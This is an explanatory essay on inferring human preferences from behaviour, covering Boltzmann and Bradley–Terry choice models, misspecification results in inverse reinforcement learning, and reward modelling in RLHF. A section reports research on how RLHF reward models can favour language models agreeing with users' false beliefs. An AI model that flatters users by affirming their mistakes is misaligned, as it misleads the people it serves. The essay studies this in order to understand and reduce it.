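Suppose a commuter always drives on dry days and always takes the bus when it rains. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for what the commuter does | Reward for the alternative | How the commuter chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
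| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Drives when it's dry and takes the bus when it's wet, whatever the rewards |

All three make the same predictions in all weather, so more observation can't separate them. But they imply different actions for a robot designed to help. On a rainy morning, the robot should book a bus ticket for the rational commuter and keep the anti-rational one off the bus, while the indifferent one doesn't care what the robot does.

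For any other explanation, the robot can also reverse the sign of every reward, assume that the person pursues the opposite of what they want, and still predict the same behaviour.

The Boltzmann formula can express all three explanations. The product βu stays the same if β and the utilities both change sign, so a negative β with negated utilities predicts the same choices. If β = 0 and the defaults are unequal, as the information-cost derivation allows, the formula reproduces any behaviour as pure habit. Modellers rule out both alternatives by assuming, before they see any data, that β is positive and the defaults are equal.

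When several theories fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this would help, and measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The programs for the three explanations in the table are hardly longer, because each needs only the commuter's rule and a line or two of code.

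A realistic explanation would probably be longer. It might state that the commuter wants to arrive early but overestimates how much rain slows down traffic, and it would have to specify the size of that error. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the explanations in the table. It also wouldn't help choose between the realistic explanation and its mirror image, which would be about the same length.

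The argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, and the result about mirror images doesn't depend on it. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so an explanation must contain information that the behaviour lacks.

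### Where the missing information can come from

People infer one another's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough to infer what people want.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice has very strong cards in a poker game against Bob, who is betting very confidently. She might want to win money and judge from her cards that she probably will. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Either way, she stays in the game. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's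 behaviour. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain doesn't have named variables.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving people a known goal, as Reddy et al. and Ghosal et al. did, and inferring their errors from their behaviour. This assumes that people adopt the assigned goal and make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

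In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, their method used tasks with known rewards and also assumed that people are close to noisily rational. The learner started with a noisily rational planner with many adjustable parameters, then changed it to fit the behaviour. It was unlikely to reach the anti-rational explanation because that explanation is far from the starting point. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge.

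### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much harm a wrong assumption about the planner does when the robot has unlimited data. They assume that the states and actions are finite in number and that the robot knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. The robot then finds a reward function for which the Boltzmann model, with ordinary Q-values, gives those same frequencies.

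An inferred reward function can be judged against the true one by two standards. The weaker standard requires only that both have the same best policies. The stronger requires that both rank all policies in the same order.

The robot meets the weaker standard exactly when the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions are always the most common. The errors can otherwise have any pattern. The robot meets the stronger standard only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula, though the robot's value for β can be wrong.

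For example, suppose routes A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. The person often forgets about B, so they take A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 will correctly infer that A is best, but also that C is better than B by 0.41. Its advice will be right as long as A is open, but if A closes, it will recommend C instead of B.

These results show that the robot still learns the best policy if β varies from one state to another, because the best action is still the most common one in every state. Similar options can cause a more serious error. If two near-identical buses are each slightly better than the car, but each gets a quarter of the trips and the car gets half, the car will seem best to the robot. A lasting habit of taking a worse route has the same effect, because the robot mistakes the habit for a preference.

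Even the soft recursion, which roboticists also call a Boltzmann model, can fail the weaker standard. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person who follows it may take a worse action more often than a better one. Suppose that in the three-road example, roads 1 and 2 are each worse than road 3 by 0.1. At β = 1, the soft model predicts that the person takes the stretch shared by roads 1 and 2 with probability 0.64. A robot that uses ordinary Q-values would conclude that this stretch leads to something better than road 3.

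The Boltzmann model is still much more robust to error than the assumption of perfect choice, which Skalse and Abate found is not robust to any error. But their guarantee about β applies only with unlimited data. Ghosal and colleagues showed that with little data, a β that is too high can make a robot confident in the wrong reward.

### Small errors with large effects

The robot also has to know how much people care about the future. Researchers usually represent this with a discount factor γ, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much as one now.

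Suppose someone can take a loan that gives a reward of 1,970 now and −2,000 one step later. With γ = 0.98, the loan is worth 10 to them, so at β = 1 they almost always take it. A robot that assumes γ = 0.99 calculates that the loan is worth −10 to them. To explain why they keep borrowing, the robot has to infer different rewards, perhaps including one for being in debt.

A small error about what actions do can have the same effect. A bet that wins or loses 1,000 has an expected value of 20 if the chance of winning is 51%, and −20 if it is 49%.

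Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that errors in the inferred reward function can be large however close the assumed discount rate, γ, is to the true one. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. No error in γ is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The proof assumes that actions affect what happens next and that any reward function is possible. They proved a similar result for errors in the assumed effects of actions.

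Both examples depend on large rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that a robot might avoid the problem by considering only some reward functions, as long as the true one is among them. They note that these results apply to nearly any sensible model of choice, so the results are not a reason to prefer a different model to Boltzmann's.

A third result is that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. If one option is better than another by 0.01, a person with β = 1 chooses it 50.25% of the time. A robot that estimates this figure as 49.75% will infer the opposite preference. Even after 40,000 observed choices, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points, so a robot could easily make this mistake. Skalse and Abate proved that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards has this weakness.

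The distance measure behind this result ignores how strong a preference is, which makes the result seem more alarming than it is. It counts reversing a preference of 0.01 as much as reversing a preference of 10, even though a robot that makes the first mistake loses only 0.01 each time it acts on it.

### When the error stays bounded

Hong and colleagues also started with a worst case. They considered actions that vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel, and a robot that chooses the reward function under which the recorded actions are most likely. They proved that for any finite set of recorded actions and any model of a driver's behavior, some driver could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and yet have a reward function that the robot gets badly wrong, with a squared error that can be more than half the largest possible value.

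To construct such a driver, Hong and colleagues change the probabilities only at the exact angles in the data. For example, the driver might especially favour 12.3417 degrees. This hardly affects the driver's overall behaviour, but the robot's data consist entirely of these angles. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

They then proved a more encouraging result, which needs two assumptions. First, exactly one reward function must fit the data best when the robot uses the correct model. Second, as the reward changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c, under both the true model and the assumed one. This means, for example, that an action can't become less likely and then more likely again as one reward steadily increases. With these assumptions,

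average squared error ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the relative entropy between the person's true action probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the states the person visits. The error is the distance from the reward function that the correct model would infer from the same data.

Suppose a robot is estimating how much better one route is than another, and the answer lies between −2 and 2. The true difference is 1, so the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the person will take the better route 73% of the time. The person actually takes it 70% of the time, because they always act as though the difference were 0.15 lower. Then D is about 0.0024 and c is about 0.09, so the error can't exceed about 0.23. With plenty of data, the robot would infer a difference of 0.85, an error of 0.15.

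The guarantee weakens when choices can be nearly certain. If the difference between the routes could be anywhere from −6 to 6, c would fall to about 0.002 and the bound would rise to about 1.5. The bound would then be larger than the true difference, so it wouldn't guarantee that the robot identifies the better route.

Skalse and Abate object that there is rarely a single best-fitting reward function, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often the second assumption holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that even a simple navigation problem can violate that assumption. Skalse and Abate also criticise the measure of error, because doubling every reward counts as a large error even though it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

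Hong and colleagues ran experiments in simple grids and the Lunar Lander game, using several simulated biases and one derived from human players. They found that small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. These results are consistent with the worst cases, which show only that large errors are possible.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

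If a robot knows how a person errs, the errors can be useful evidence of their goals. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver in traffic. A driver who plans well merges and stays in the lane whether or not they like speed, so a robot can't tell if they do. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, even though this doesn't help in the end. A robot that knows the driver is short-sighted can infer the preference from this mistake.

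To find out how often this happens, they simulated people in 20 randomly generated environments with 10 states and two actions, using 64 possible reward functions. They made the simulated people irrational in eight ways, including Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The robot had an exact model of how each person chose, and used Bayes' rule to infer that person's reward function from up to 30 steps.

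The robot learned more from irrational people than from perfectly rational ones for at least some strengths of every bias except a version of prospect theory. With 30 steps, a particular degree of optimism was the most informative, followed by a distorted sense of control and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. These results compare only the best setting of each bias, so they don't show that mistakes are usually informative.

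The results reversed when the robot treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann choosers. Its inferences were much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. The robot's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A robot that gives all 64 functions equal probability scores 4.2, and it can only do worse than that on average by becoming confident in wrong answers.

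A robot that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. However, these were simulations in which each person had one known type of bias. Real people have several at once, and a robot would have to find out which.

### The two-option model behind language models

The same questions arise when companies train language models from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these judgements. The usual rule for the prediction is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

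P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βr_A) gives

P(A over B) = exp(βr_A) / (exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B))

which is the Boltzmann formula with two options. Merker and colleagues used the same rule when their robot asked people to choose between two movements.

The formula appears again when the language model is trained to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(βr). This matches the information-cost derivation, with the original probabilities as the defaults, but β now measures how strongly training favours high rewards rather than human rationality.

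With only two answers, Bradley–Terry can fit any probability strictly between 0 and 1. With three or more, it is restrictive because two comparisons determine the third, as in the canteen example of Luce's rule. If people prefer A to B and B to C by odds of two to one each, the model implies that they prefer A to C by four to one, but real preferences don't have to follow this rule.

Under a Boltzmann model, if people prefer A to B and B to C by odds of two to one each, they must prefer A to C by four to one. Real preferences don't have to follow this rule.

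### A reward gap with the wrong sign

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how such a mismatch could affect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. They proved that if people's preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly and data is unlimited, the reward model's average preference for agreement equals the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

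Without that assumption, the two can have opposite signs. In their counterexample, a user has stated a false belief and there are four possible answers. Answers a and b agree with the user, and the language model gives them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. Answers c and d correct the mistake and have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, with weights based on how often the language model gives each answer.

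| Comparison | People who prefer the agreeing answer | Log-odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a with c | 41.4% | −0.35 | 0.125 |
| a with d | 12.6% | −1.94 | 0.042 |
| b with c | 35.6% | −0.59 | 0.625 |
| b with d | 98.0% | 3.89 | 0.208 |

The weighted average of the log-odds is 0.32, in favour of agreement. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are on average about 0.07 higher for the correcting answers than for the agreeing ones. The rewards are about −0.27 for a, 0.02 for b, 0.15 for c and −0.28 for d.

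People's preferences among answers b, c and d go in a circle, with 98% preferring b to d, 94% preferring d to c, and 64% preferring c to b. No set of scores can rank b above d, d above c, and c above b, so the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts that only 58% of people prefer b to d.

It is debatable which of the two numbers has the wrong sign. The average log-odds are positive only because of the lopsided comparison between b and d. Across all four comparisons, with the same weights, people choose the agreeing answer about 48% of the time, so the fitted rewards favor the correcting answer, as most choices do. In this example, the error would also make the trained model less sycophantic, but swapping the labels "agreeing" and "correcting" gives an equally valid example in which it would make the model more sycophantic.

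Shapira and colleagues proved that the sign will be right if the tilt is large enough compared with the model's errors. If all the true and predicted probabilities in these comparisons lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the average error in the predicted probabilities is ε, then

reward gap ≥ tilt − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

In the counterexample, δ is 0.02 and ε is about 0.17, so the formula guarantees only that the gap is above about −8.5. Near-certain preferences make the guarantee very weak, as they do for Hong and colleagues' bound.

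Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's false belief above correction. For each of many prompts containing such a belief, they had language models write 128 answers, with instructions to agree in half and correct the user in the other half. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several new answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

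These measurements don't show whether the annotators preferred agreement or whether the Bradley–Terry model misrepresented their preferences. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models could have been responding to the style of the answers, which the instructions may also have affected.

### Trusting some comparisons less

If annotators share a bias, changing β for all of them at once won't correct the inferred reward. Suppose three out of four people prefer a biased answer to a correct one. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the biased answer a reward higher by log(3)/β, or about 1.1 at β = 1. Changing β changes the size of this gap but never reverses it, as Skalse and Abate's result would suggest.

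Horter and colleagues instead lower β for the comparisons that look biased. They ask another language model to estimate the probability D_f that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D_f)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D_f = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D_f = 0.9 gets 0.02.

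If the judge assigns these values to the one correct choice and the three biased ones, the best-fitting reward is now about 3.6 higher for the correct answer. This result depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge swapped the two values, the reward would be about 5.8 higher for the biased answer, a much larger error than with β = 1 for everyone.

The researchers tested the method on a large set of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer in three out of four comparisons, trained a reward model on these comparisons, and used it to train a language model.

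| Language model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β = 1 for every comparison | 1.8% |
| Trained with β adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did about as badly as β = 1. When the simulated annotators chose the biased answer only half the time, the adjusted method gave 82.7% correct answers, compared with 47.9% for β = 1. The training had no significant effect on a separate test of truthfulness.

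Most of the improvement came from biases that the judge could identify. The adjusted method beat the fixed one by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four types where the judge's accuracy was below 55%. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to get the direction wrong.

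The experiment used simulated annotators, and every question had a known best answer, so it doesn't show how the method would work on matters of taste or value, where the judge would have to decide which human preferences to take seriously. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that their method overrides people only where psychologists have established that people tend to make mistakes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judge supplies the normative assumption that can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

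### The case for the simple model

One can accept most of these results and still defend the Boltzmann model. It finds the best policy whenever people's best options are also their most common choices, which may often be true of familiar tasks. It needs few parameters, and replacing it doesn't remove the sensitivity to discount rates. Assuming a bias that people don't have can also make inference worse, as Tung and colleagues found with prospect theory, so independent noise may be the safer assumption when a robot's designers don't know which bias to expect.

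This defence is weakest when the robot has good evidence about a particular error. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that even a rough model of the right bias is then better than treating the error as noise.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which better models of human error wouldn't answer. They argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people's values mean to them, and that a single utility scale neglects values that people can't measure against each other. An annotator who cares about both kindness and accuracy might choose by kindness in one comparison and by accuracy in the next. The annotator's choices could then go in a circle, like those in the sycophancy example, even without any mistakes.
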